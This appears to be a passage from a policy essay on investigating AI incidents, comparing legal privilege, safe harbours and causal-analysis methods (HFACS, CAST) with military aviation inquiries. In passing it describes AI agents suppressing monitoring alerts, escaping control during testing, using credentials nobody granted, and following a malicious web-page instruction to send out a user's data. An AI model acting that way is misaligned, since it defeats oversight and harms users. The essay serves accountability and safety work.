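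The case is therefore mixed evidence for keeping the inquiries separate. It shows how easily questions about punishment can dominate after a legal inquiry, but it does not show what the radar crew or the pilots would have added in confidence. The Air Force has published no safety-board findings on the shootdown to compare with those of the legal inquiry. Under its present rules, a safety board investigating friendly fire could promise such witnesses confidentiality.

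### Publishing findings without the testimony

Canada protects witnesses while publishing much more of its safety investigators' conclusions than the United States does. Like an American safety board, the Royal Canadian Air Force's flight safety investigators work only to prevent accidents, and they keep witness statements confidential. But they publish reports that explain the causes of serious accidents and recommend preventive measures. After a Cyclone helicopter crashed off Greece in April 2020, killing all six people aboard, their public report explained how the flight-control software had responded when the pilot manually overrode the autopilot.

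This arrangement lets families, mechanics and outside engineers read the conclusions without seeing who said what. American witnesses might still speak less freely if their own safety boards published findings. But protecting candour is a much stronger reason to withhold testimony than to withhold conclusions, and the D.C. Circuit drew a related distinction in 1963 between the mechanics' findings and confidential statements.

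Publishing a report can still expose a witness in a small unit. If the report concludes that a supervisor told a mechanic to skip a check, and only those two were in the hangar, readers will guess who talked. If other evidence supports the general finding that the unit routinely skipped checks under time pressure, investigators could publish that finding and keep the conversation confidential.

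## Protecting candid testimony in AI companies

The Air Force can keep its promise to a witness because it controls most of what the witness has reason to fear. It employs the mechanic, runs the disciplinary system, holds the safety board's files and can repair the rest of the fleet. It also faces fewer lawsuits than a private company would, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members generally can't sue the government over injuries they suffer in the course of their duties. They can still sue manufacturers, which is how Machin's and Hoover's cases reached the courts.

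An AI company has much less control than the military over what happens to people who testify. Suppose an engineer switched off a monitoring tool to meet a launch date, and an agent then damaged a customer's systems. The company can promise not to fire the engineer, but it can't stop the customer from suing, a regulator from demanding the interview notes, shareholders from accusing the directors of hiding a risk, or a prosecutor from bringing charges.

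Managers also face legal risk. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* lists ten counts, including negligence and product liability, and reports that the state wants to hold Altman personally liable. The Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* also accuses the company of suppressing internal safety warnings. These are allegations, but a manager at any AI company who has overruled a warning now has reason to see a lawyer before talking to a safety investigator.

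### Whom attorney–client privilege protects

A US company that wants to keep an internal investigation confidential usually puts lawyers in charge of it. Attorney–client privilege covers confidential communications made to obtain legal advice. The law firm Skadden (2017) explains that the privilege can cover interviews with employees and exchanges with technical experts the lawyers hire, but typically doesn't cover the facts of the incident. A related rule, work-product protection, covers documents a company prepares because it expects a lawsuit.

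| | Attorney–client privilege | Safety privilege |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds it | The company | The heads of government agencies |
| Purpose | Legal advice for the company | Preventing another mishap |
| Can the employer punish a witness over a protected statement? | Yes | No, unless the witness lied |
| Effect of sharing it more widely | May end the protection | None, if the readers need it to prevent mishaps |

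A company's legal privilege gives little protection to the engineers its lawyers interview. The lawyers normally begin by warning them that they represent the company and that only the company can decide to waive the privilege. The company could later give the interview notes to prosecutors in the hope of lenient treatment for itself.

Privilege is also an awkward tool for preventing accidents, because courts look at why a company commissioned a report. After the bank Capital One lost customer data, a judge ordered it to hand over its consultant's findings. According to National Law Review's *Dicey Application of Legal Privilege in Data Cases*, the court asked whether litigation was a real likelihood when the consultant wrote the report, and whether the consultant would have written much the same report if no lawsuit had been expected.

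Clark Hill, a law firm that had also been breached, lost a similar argument even though its outside lawyers had directed the consultant. The court found that Clark Hill wanted cybersecurity expertise rather than legal advice, according to the law firm Alston & Bird (2021). Under these rulings, a report that would help engineers fix the system is less likely to stay confidential than one written only for lawyers.

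### How lawyers changed breach investigations

*How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023) examines what these rules do in practice. It draws on 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes, held between 2020 and 2022, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others who deal with cyberattacks. The interviewees included lawyers at 70 per cent of the law firms that worked with more than two major cyber insurers, and investigators at 65 per cent of the comparable security firms.

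None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in under 5 per cent of cases, because it would have to document "all the screw ups". One lawyer said that about three-quarters of cases produced a written report before the Capital One ruling, and that at least three-quarters now do not.

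The lawyers were especially wary of written recommendations. If an investigator listed nine improvements and the company made only three, the next victim's lawyer could use the other six as evidence of negligence. Many lawyers thought telling the company orally was enough. Investigators disagreed, because staff leave and a list of 7,000 internet addresses is impractical to read out over the phone. They also said that IT departments have trouble getting money for repairs without a written recommendation.

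Several lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company's defences had been good. The worst failures are therefore the least likely to be in the record, which seriously limits what anyone can learn from it.

Outsiders also got less information. One law firm never gave regulators documents and answered their questions only orally. A regulator had mostly stopped asking for reports because usually nobody had written one.

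After its 2013 data breach, the retailer Target used an arrangement similar to the military's two boards. It ran one investigation for the payment card industry and accepted that plaintiffs could see it. It ran another under its lawyers, which a court largely protected from disclosure. None of the lawyers in the study ran investigations this way, mainly because of the cost. Unlike a safety board's investigation, Target's second one was also meant to help defend the company.

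Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or what causes it, and they didn't interview companies' in-house general counsel. Still, lawyers described their own advice and often named the ruling that had changed it, which is fairly strong evidence about motive. The evidence of harm to security is weaker because it consists mostly of the opinions of investigators, who earn money by writing reports.

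*Six Considerations to Preserve Privilege*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, defends privilege on the grounds that people speak candidly in privileged material, as the privilege intends. That is probably true of an interview with a lawyer, but a candid answer does little for safety if it never reaches the engineers. In a more recent guide, *Privilege Under Pressure*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig reports that some courts remain sceptical and suggests that companies manage who receives updates on an investigation.

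AI developers could well be more guarded than the companies in the study. A hacked company can present itself as at least partly a victim, which is harder for a developer whose own agent attacked someone.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of misleading the public about its safeguards and then thwarting the state's investigation. Bonta claims that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders.

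OpenAI did tell his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint states that the company had publicly disclosed 27. If both figures count the same kind of event, the public had heard about only a third of them.

An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including publishing technical and independent reports, and that Bonta appeared to be singling OpenAI out for a challenge every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

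Bonta now cites some of that openness as evidence against OpenAI. In October the company reported that agents inside it could suppress monitoring alerts, and a month later it published research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise. A lawyer at another developer could reasonably conclude that publishing less is safer.

Saying little is risky too, since Bonta is also suing OpenAI for withholding information. A state investigation backed by a subpoena produced a figure about three times as high as voluntary disclosure had. Litigation pressure therefore seems to bring out more facts, at least about how often something happened, but it is much less likely to produce a frank account of why it happened.

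The fines alone would be minor for OpenAI. California law allows $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, so if a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would together owe $400,000. A court could count the violations very differently. Bonta also wants the company to surrender any profits from the alleged violations and a judge to order changes to its practices, both of which could cost far more.

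### Records that should stay open

Any new protection needs a clear boundary, and the best one is probably whether an item would exist without the investigation. Courts and regulators should always be able to obtain test results, staff messages from before the incident, and the logs, model records and other technical evidence that a company should save after a failure. Sidhu and colleagues add organisational records that are easy to overlook: registers of the risks a company assumed, changes to safeguards, and records of how staff approved a decision or raised a concern.

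These records can stay open to a court without being published, because a judge can restrict who reads trade secrets or customers' conversations. But a company shouldn't be able to make a log confidential by attaching it to an interview.

Investigators will also produce new evidence by rerunning the model. The number of failures in 300 runs is factual, like a mechanic's measurement of a broken propeller, so it should be open. An agent's explanation of what it did should also be open, because investigators can get its transcript without promising it confidentiality.

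### A privilege for testimony

Congress could make statements to an AI safety investigator confidential and bar their use in lawsuits, prosecutions and discipline. This would protect evidence that logs rarely contain, such as why an engineer switched off a monitor and who seemed to want it off. Congress has already done part of this in civil aviation, where a statute keeps the NTSB's reports out of lawsuits for damages.

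The law would have to bind state courts and state attorneys general, or a witness in San Francisco would gain little from it. States would probably resist. The privilege should also apply only to interviews by an investigator from outside the company. Otherwise, a company could make any awkward conversation privileged by holding it as part of its own "safety inquiry".

If a privilege covers only testimony, plaintiffs can still use the written analysis, so lawyers will still tell investigators not to write one. Schwarcz and colleagues therefore propose a broader privilege for cyberattacks that covers the whole response, including final reports and messages among technical staff. A breach would trigger it whether or not a lawyer was involved, and the company would not lose it by sharing a report with an insurer or regulator. They exclude security work done before a breach, because they found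 little sign in their interviews that fear of disclosure was discouraging that work.

Their second proposal, which could replace the first or add to it, follows Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. That rule generally stops an injured person from using a later repair to prove that a company was at fault. A similar rule could stop plaintiffs from using a safety report's findings and recommendations to prove fault, while still letting everyone read them.

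For AI, the best combination is probably confidential testimony, public findings that nobody can use as proof of fault, and open records. This would give the public about as much information as Canada's military reports do. It could still embarrass a company, so some lawyers would still prefer that nobody wrote anything down. The law should require a report for serious incidents.

### Safe harbours and immunity

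A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting an incident promptly. GovAI recommends trying safe harbours for candid early reports. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes protecting developers from liability that arises from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also suggests that developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they participate in good faith, which would reward reporting without excusing any harm.

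A safe harbour helps regulators hear about a fault while other companies can still avoid it. But a company with a dangerous product could gain protection just by reporting quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harms, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for a developer's other obligations. A sensible compromise would reduce regulatory fines for companies that report promptly but leave injured people free to claim compensation.

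Who grants the safe harbour matters as much as its terms. In November the White House urged federal agencies to offer relief, but that relief would not stop a state from suing, and states brought the two largest government cases against OpenAI described here.

Lawmakers could instead protect individuals and leave the company fully liable, so it keeps its financial incentive to run a safer product. The narrow form of individual protection, *use immunity*, stops prosecutors from using a person's statement, or anything they learn from it, against that person. They can still bring charges based on independent evidence. This suits engineers, who are often the best source on what went wrong and the least able to pay for a lawyer.

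Immunity can also cause a prosecution to fail. Congress gave Oliver North, a White House aide, immunity for his televised testimony about secret arms sales to Iran. In 1990 an appeals court set aside his convictions because the testimony might have influenced witnesses at his trial. An AI investigator should therefore consult prosecutors before offering immunity to a senior executive, and should rarely need to offer it to the person who made the final decision to launch. Immunity also doesn't remove an employer's reason to keep its staff quiet, since their statements could still cause it to lose a lawsuit.

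### Whistleblowers and confidential reports

Whistleblower laws restrict employers directly. California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against employees responsible for managing critical safety risks who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the Act. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections help when a manager suppresses a warning, but they help much less when someone wants to admit their own mistake. Many useful near misses also involve neither a violation nor a catastrophic danger.

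Aviation improved its collection of near-miss reports by giving the job to an agency that could not punish pilots. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made a similar mistake on the same approach and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA. The FAA set up a reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots distrusted it because the FAA could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power over them, took over the scheme the following year.

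Pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers can report what went wrong to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then remove identifying details, return the part of the form with the person's name on it, and add the account to a public database. The FAA does not use these reports to punish people. It also waives the fine or suspension for an inadvertent violation if the person reported it within ten days and has had no violation in the previous five years. These protections do not cover accidents or crimes.

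An AI version could collect reports of an agent using credentials nobody gave it, or of a test that staff skipped under pressure. Returning the names would be useful even without a new legal privilege, because a subpoena can't recover what the recipient no longer has. But the scheme could not replace an investigation, because nobody verifies most of the reports and they don't show how often a problem occurs.

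Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation. The Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier labs, so a detailed account of an escape from a particular kind of test could easily identify the company and perhaps the team. The body running the scheme might have to withhold some reports until it had similar ones from other labs. There are far more deployers, so their staff would be easier to protect.

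The AI industry has no obvious equivalent of NASA. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI belong to an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, but the Future of Life Institute (2025) found it unclear how the agreement is used. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), an industry body, says the whole field is in the early stages of building such mechanisms. Staff may hesitate to confess mistakes to an organisation their employers belong to. A technical agency with no power to fine anyone would be better placed to receive their reports.

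### Would protection shelter negligence?

A reckless company could benefit from these protections. Its managers might ignore repeated warnings, then give an investigator a full and frank account that the victims would never hear. Schwarcz and colleagues point out that even the threat of litigation can deter carelessness, although most cyberattacks never lead to a lawsuit.

The proposed answer is to separate the evidence for accountability from the effort to repair the system. The law would keep a company's response confidential only if it also required the company to preserve and disclose the underlying evidence. The most ambitious version would automatically collect server logs, disk images and files, which plaintiffs could obtain without relying on the company's own account. Victims might get more usable evidence than they do now, when the company decides what to save and its lawyers may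 have told the investigator not to write a report.

The reply is convincing where records show what managers knew. If an engineer warned a vice president by email, a plaintiff can still obtain the email and question both of them under oath. The reply is weaker where the warning was spoken and everyone involved later denies it. In a few such cases, a confidential statement will be the only proof of recklessness, and the victims will lose because they can't use it. Some of those witnesses, though, would have said nothing without the promise of confidentiality.

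The protection should also end if the company fails to act on a recommendation. If an investigator recommends narrowing an AI system's permissions, the company does nothing, and the same failure injures someone else, that person should be able to use the recommendation to show that the company knew of the danger. Lawyers would dislike this rule for the same reason they dislike written recommendations today. But a company could satisfy it by making the recommended repair, or by recording at the time a good reason for choosing a different repair.

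## Tracing causes beyond the operator and the model

A witness who talks freely may give a safety board many reasons for an accident, such as a skipped check, a hurried supervisor, a confusing manual and a shortage of mechanics. The board must then work out which of these contributed and how they were connected.

The Department of the Air Force has its boards start with *factors*, meaning anything deficient or out of the ordinary that contributed to the outcome. If the factor is something a person did, the board describes how the person should have done it, how they did it, why the two differed and how the difference affected the accident. The board also explains which plausible causes it investigated and ruled out. If two laboratories disagree, it must include both reports and explain why it rejected one.

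Boards count a factor as a *cause* only if correcting it would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. They exclude faults that merely followed from an earlier cause. They may also exclude the event that started an emergency if the crew should have been able to recover from it. This makes it easy to blame a pilot for a mechanical fault. An AI company could similarly argue that its model did not cause a death because a nurse should have caught the error.

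Under another rule, however, an object or a publication can almost never be a cause, because somebody was responsible for making sure the object worked or the publication was correct. So a board could not give "the model hallucinated" as a cause. It would have to establish who should have prevented or contained the hallucination, and whether they did everything one could reasonably expect of them.

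Finally, the board writes its *findings*, which list the events of the accident in chronological order, one sentence for each. The sequence may start years before the crash, with a design fault or a poor training programme. The board tests the sequence by starting at the last finding, asking "why?" and checking that the previous finding gives the answer, then repeating this back to the first finding. Sluss says in *Writing the Report* that investigators often make their findings too long.

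A causal finding must state who did what, and why. The department's example is a pilot who failed to lower the landing gear because of distraction. The source of the distraction goes in the separate discussion of factors, so anyone who reads only the findings will mainly see the pilot's mistake.

### The four layers of HFACS

HFACS helps boards look for what led to a mistake. It grew out of the psychologist James Reason's 1990 book *Human Error*, which distinguished active failures (the last mistakes before an accident) from latent failures (weaknesses elsewhere in an organisation that can go unnoticed for years). Reason later compared an organisation's defences to slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens when the holes line up.

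Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann turned these ideas into a classification for US naval aviation in the 1990s. The Naval Safety Center's early text, *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, calls it simplistic, if not naive, to write accidents off as "aircrew error". The current edition, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (DoD HFACS) version 8.0* (2022), has four layers, which the table illustrates with an invented truck crash.

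| Layer | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Errors and deliberate departures from the rules | The driver takes a bend too fast |
| Preconditions | The person's state, surroundings, equipment, teamwork and training | The driver has been awake for 20 hours |
| Supervision | Decisions and habits of leaders within the unit | A sergeant assigns the trip without checking how long the driver has slept |
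| Organisation | Resources, policies, formal training and the wider culture | The service has cut the number of drivers but not the number of trips |

Investigators establish the causes and how they are connected before choosing codes from each layer. They must state the evidence for every code in writing. If that is difficult, the code probably doesn't fit.

The codes can classify a deliberate departure from the rules as, for example, a workaround that seemed best at the time, a routine breach that the unit tolerates, or indiscipline. If everyone takes the same shortcut, retraining one driver will do little to stop it.

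The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) requires investigators to identify at least one precondition for every unsafe act, so they can't stop at "driver error". It has no general requirement to find an organisational cause. However, if investigators choose a code for faulty technology, such as an automated system that created a hazard, they must also determine which organisational problems with resources and policy apply. People investigating AI failures should adopt this rule, because it leads them from a badly designed tool to the people who bought and approved it.

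### How consistently investigators use HFACS

The Air Force has built HFACS into its reporting software. The software won't accept most reports without a code, according to The Mobility Forum's *Human Factors Analysis and Classification System 8.0*. The resulting data are useful for spotting trends only if different boards would code the same accident in much the same way.

Simple agreement is a misleading measure of this, because most codes don't apply to most accidents. Suppose two boards choose ten codes each from a list of 100, and five of their choices match. They agree on 90 of the 100 codes, but only because they both left out 85. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

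κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.90, and *p*ₑ is the agreement we would expect if each board chose its ten codes at random, which is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82. Kappa is therefore about 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance.

In 2011 O'Connor and Walker published a test of an earlier Defense Department version. They divided 204 students training as military aviation safety officers into 30 groups and gave each group the evidence from one of two accidents. Reliability was acceptable for only 56.9 per cent of the codes. The groups mostly agreed about what had not contributed, with agreement of at least 50 per cent on 91 per cent of the codes they left out but on only 14.6 per cent of the codes they selected. Real boards have more experienced members, but they must collect their own evidence, which gives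 them another reason to differ.

Olsen and Shorrock got similarly poor results in 2010 from three field studies of an Australian version of HFACS at a military air traffic control unit. Agreement was low for broad categories as well as detailed codes, and people were inconsistent even with their own earlier coding. By contrast, a 2015 review found that most of 14 published studies reported acceptable reliability, although two of its three authors had created HFACS. The Air Force adopted version 8.0 of DoD HFACS in April 2023, partly to make coding more reliable (Mehringer, 2023, *Department of the Air Force transition to DoD HFACS 8.0 early April*). The new version merges some overlapping codes, which should help, but these studies all came before it.

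Another criticism is that investigators often record no causes at the supervisory and organisational levels. In 2007 Shappell, Wiegmann and colleagues analysed 1,020 US commercial aviation accidents and found far fewer causes at these levels than causes involving the crew or the environment. Management may have contributed less often, but the analysts worked from existing reports, so they could code only what the original investigators had looked for. Li and Harris did find significant links between organisational failings and pilots' errors in 523 accidents in Taiwan's air force.

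The Defense Department's guide may add to the problem by advising investigators to be willing to drop contentious codes. A finding about a general's staffing decision is much more likely to start an argument than one about a tired driver.

### CAST

Kroll and colleagues criticise the Swiss cheese model for assuming that failures are random. The criticism is a little unfair to Reason, who traced many of the holes to management decisions, but the picture does make the slices look independent.

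A shared cause can make several defences fail together far more often than they would if they failed independently. If four defences each fail independently 10 per cent of the time, all four will fail together once in 10,000 occasions. Suppose instead that a staff shortage affects 5 per cent of occasions and raises each defence's failure rate to 50 per cent on those occasions, while its average failure rate stays at 10 per cent. All four will then fail together about once in 316 occasions, roughly 30 times as often.

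Causal Analysis based on System Theory (CAST) is better suited to finding such connections. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed it from the idea that safety is a matter of control. A control can be an inspection, an alarm, a rule or a piece of software, as long as it helps keep the system within safe limits. The person or computer operating a control has some picture of what is going on, and an accident can happen because that picture is wrong, even if nothing has broken. Leveson's 2019 handbook sets out five steps:

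1. Define the system, the loss and the hazard behind it, then describe the events without blaming anyone.
2. Draw the controls that were supposed to prevent the hazard, from the equipment up to managers, manufacturers and regulators. Show how instructions pass down and information passes up.
3. For each controller, establish its responsibilities, what it did, what information it had and why its actions made sense at the time.
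4. Look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication, a weak safety culture or gradual changes that nobody reviewed.
5. Recommend improvements to the structure and a way to check that they work.

CAST's main advantage over HFACS is that investigators have to put managers and regulators into a diagram before deciding whether they contributed. The diagram also shows which people needed information from one another. But HFACS produces counts that an air force can compare across hundreds of accidents, which is much harder with a diagram drawn for one case.

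CAST also takes longer, although there is little good evidence on how much longer. Leveson argues that collecting evidence takes up most of an investigation whatever the method. As a rough guess, a CAST analysis with ten controllers might need a day of interviews and half a day of analysis for each. That makes 15 working days for one investigator, or a week for three. Air Force safety boards nominally spend two weeks on findings and recommendations. The extra work seems worthwhile for a death or the loss of an expensive aircraft, but not for every minor injury.

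### The F-35A crash in Alaska

On 28 January 2025, a US Air Force F-35A fighter worth $196.5 million crashed at Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska. The pilot ejected with minor injuries. The Air Force released the legal board's report that August. *Cold Comfort Conference Call*, by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, examines it in detail.

Three days before the crash, mechanics replaced the hydraulic fluid in the landing-gear struts. Laboratory tests later showed that about a third of the fluid in the nose strut and the right main strut was water. The fluid came from a barrel that the unit had marked as empty in April 2024 but never thrown away. One of the unit's barrels had stood outside in bad weather for at least six weeks at a base in Japan, but the records were too poor to establish whether it was the same barrel.

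The programme that controlled the fluid was understaffed and often changed supervisors. Nobody had appointed a primary manager, so a junior airman took on the job. The managers didn't lock the barrels, watch mechanics fill the servicing carts or record which barrel each cart was filled from.

According to the 354th Fighter Wing's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report Released for Eielson F-35 Crash*, ice in the nose strut stopped the front landing gear from retracting properly after take-off. The nose wheel was stuck about 25 degrees to the left, and the pilot ran checklists that reduced the angle only to 17 degrees. The pilot then asked for a conference call with Lockheed Martin, the manufacturer. Five engineers joined, along with a senior officer and the base's supervisor of flying, who relayed messages to the pilot by radio.

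The group considered having the aircraft catch a cable on the runway, but feared that the crooked wheel would make it roll over or leave the runway. The pilot instead tried a touch-and-go, in which the aircraft briefly touches the runway and takes off again. The first attempt, on the main wheels only, did not straighten the nose wheel, and ice kept the right main strut from fully extending afterward.

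The pilot now reported five new fault codes, including some about the main landing gear. The senior officer remembered the engineers going through all five, but the engineers said they had received only three, all about the nose gear. The pilot also had a flight-control warning, and the checklist did not list all its possible causes.

The second touch-and-go, on all three wheels, brought the nose wheel to 6 degrees, but now the left main strut stayed compressed too. Sensors on these struts detect whether the aircraft's weight is on its wheels. All the valid signals indicated the aircraft was on the ground, so the flight-control software switched to ground mode, which makes the aircraft very hard to control in the air. The pilot ejected 20 seconds after leaving the runway.

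In an April 2024 maintenance circular, Lockheed Martin had warned that these sensors failed more often in extreme cold and that ignoring a fault could make the aircraft hard to control on a later flight. The legal board thought the people on the call would probably have advised a full landing or a controlled ejection if they had considered this risk. Aerossurance points out that the sensors had not failed, since the struts really were compressed, and that the board's opinion may be affected by hindsight.

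The board also noted that another F-35A landed safely at Eielson nine days later with a similar fault. But that aircraft's nose wheel was about 10 degrees off centre, while the first aircraft's was 17 degrees off when the group ruled out the cable, so the later landing is only weak evidence that the first aircraft could have landed safely.

### The crash in HFACS and CAST

The table places the main facts in the layers of HFACS. The last column shows which layers the legal board used.

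| Layer | Facts | Legal board's codes |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | Mechanics did not follow the procedures for servicing hydraulics; the group advised the touch-and-goes | None |
| Preconditions | Extreme cold, ice in the struts, ground mode in flight, and different accounts of the fault codes | Ineffective teamwork |
| Supervision | No primary manager for the fluid, and little checking of barrels or servicing | Ineffective oversight; failure to correct hazardous practices |
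| Organisation | Too few staff, frequent changes of supervisor, poor tracking of barrels between bases, and a warning that did not affect the advice | None |

Aerossurance finds it strange that the board identified no unsafe acts, because this implies that the other failings did not affect anyone's performance. The U.S. Department of Defense does allow all three of the board's codes when a failing created a hazardous condition, even without an unsafe act. But the board also concluded that poor adherence to servicing procedures had substantially contributed to the accident, and failing to follow procedures seems to be an unsafe act.

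The lack of organisational codes is harder to defend, because the board itself described the staff shortage. The board also assigned no code to the ground-mode logic. If it had classed the software as an automated system that created a hazard, it would have had to look for organisational causes too. The board may have left the logic out because the software did what its designers intended, but the HFACS code covers design and logic as well as malfunctions.

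Investigators using CAST would start with the hazard, an airborne aircraft in ground mode, and work outwards through the controls. They would need answers to questions such as these:

- **Flight-control software:** Did the designers consider using airspeed or height to reject a false ground signal? Would that have created a new danger during a normal landing?
- **Lockheed Martin's engineers:** How could they have found a maintenance circular during an urgent call? The legal board noted that they didn't ask about the air temperature, so was anyone responsible for telling them?
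- **Supervisor of flying:** Could the engineers have received the fault codes directly, instead of through a relay?
- **Squadron leaders:** Did they know that the fluid programme had no primary manager, and which other job would have gone undone if they had appointed one?
- **Offices above the base:** Did reports of the staff shortage reach them? Who decided whether the April 2024 warning should change the pilots' checklist?

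Some of these questions may have reassuring answers. The first is probably the most valuable, because ice affected the sensors on both sides, so they were much less useful as a check on each other. Drier fluid would have prevented this crash, but another fault that compressed both struts could still put an F-35A into ground mode in the air.

### Layers of causes for an AI system

Ezell and colleagues illustrate an AI agent's cognitive errors with a coding assistant adding payments to a website. The assistant might overlook existing code (observation), fail to realise that subscribers need regular billing (understanding), build its own card form when a more secure one is available (decision-making), or leave out error handling (action). These labels describe visible faults in the agent's behaviour without implying that it thinks like a person.

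An investigator should then look for the system and contextual factors behind each error, much as HFACS requires a precondition for every act. Suppose an agent follows a malicious instruction on a web page and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The system factor is that the agent's software did not filter the instruction, and the contextual factor is the malicious page. The developer can improve the filter, and someone else can block the page.

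The categories sometimes overlap. A badly chosen training reward is part of the system, but the mistake may have come from how someone defined the task. Ezell and colleagues advise investigators to use whichever category helps them find a remedy.

Kroll and colleagues focus mainly on the organisations around the agent and draw six lessons from past disasters. Organisations underestimate risks, reward the wrong behaviour, rush constantly and suppress bad news. They also assume that safe parts make a safe system, and push responsibility onto operators. In AI, these failures can include treating good benchmark scores as proof of safety, or giving safety reviewers no power to stop a release.

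Two of their cases suggest checks for AI investigators. Boeing argued that a system on its 737 MAX was safe because a similar one had worked on a military tanker, but pilots did not learn about important differences, and fatal crashes followed. A model's good record in one product is similarly weak evidence of how it will perform in another with different tools and users. At Silicon Valley Bank, an internal test showed that rising interest rates could hurt the bank, and the risk department responded by changing its model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. An AI investigator should find out whether anyone changed a test after an AI model failed it.

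These cases can't show how often such behaviour leads to disaster, because Kroll and colleagues selected organisations that failed. Many rushed products do no serious harm. An investigator therefore needs evidence beyond a general culture of haste, such as a test that would probably have caught the fault but that the company dropped to meet a launch date.

The table combines both approaches into six layers for a deployed AI system. All the examples are invented.

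| Layer | What to establish | Example of a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour | Which step went wrong, and what in the training or instructions made it likely | Training rewarded finishing tasks more than asking for help |
| Interface and tools | What the system and its user could see and do | The screen hid how uncertain a prediction was |
| User's situation | The user's time, training, workload and other information | A nurse had 30 seconds to check each ranking |
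| Deployer's supervision | Who monitored the system, and what they did about problems | Managers knew that staff approved every suggestion but did nothing |
| Developer's incentives | Which deadlines, targets and rewards affected design and testing | A team skipped a test because its bonus depended on the launch date |
| Procurement and regulation | What the buyer required and what regulators checked | The contract set a target for average accuracy but no limit on dangerous errors |

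For each layer, investigators should record a cause, say that they looked and found none, or say that they couldn't look, because a blank row could mean any of these. A hospital investigating its own triage tool may often be unable to examine the developer's incentives, which would be a good reason to bring in an investigator with access to the developer.

### When to stop asking why

Investigators could keep asking "why?" until they had attributed every accident to limited money or human nature. A workable rule is to follow each line of causes back to a decision that a particular person or organisation could reasonably have made differently, if a different decision would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. Investigators should then ask what led to that decision, and stop when they run out of evidence or when the next answer is something nobody could realistically change.

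In the F-35A case, investigators might trace the cause from the water in the hydraulic fluid to the unlocked barrels, the missing manager and the shortage of staff. If records showed that the base had asked for more people and headquarters had refused, they should examine that refusal too. They need not go as far as "military budgets are limited", because that is equally true of units that keep their hydraulic fluid dry. "Competition forces AI companies to hurry" is a similarly poor final explanation, unless investigators can connect it to a decision that a company or regulator could have changed.

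Under Department of the Air Force rules, failing to provide a system or procedure can be a cause only if someone should have known it was needed and could reasonably have provided it before the accident. If nobody had seen a particular AI failure before, investigators should not call the developer's missing safeguard a cause. They can still recommend adding it, since Air Force boards may make recommendations about findings that are not causal.

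## What inquiries found when automation was involved

How far back investigators can trace an accident's causes depends partly on what their superiors asked them to examine and whose records they can see. This is easiest to judge when several inquiries have studied the same accident. When automation was involved, the first official explanation usually focused on the people at the controls, and later inquiries found causes further back.

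### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that uses radar and software to classify approaching aircraft and missiles. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator approves, and in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

The first was a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait late on 22 March. The Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery sent an electronic identification signal, which friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no reply. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide and fired in self-defence.

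Caplin (2004), the junior minister who reported to Parliament, said the immediate cause was that the battery misidentified the jet while following its own rules. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) describes what else the RAF's board of inquiry found. The Patriot's software used criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, but the board thought the criteria should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The Army had trained the crew to react quickly and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the computer to reclassify it.

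Other causes had little to do with the Patriot's software. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider air picture. Nobody had loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted identification signal. The Tornado's identification system had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no cockpit warning. The planners who wrote the return procedures had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries.

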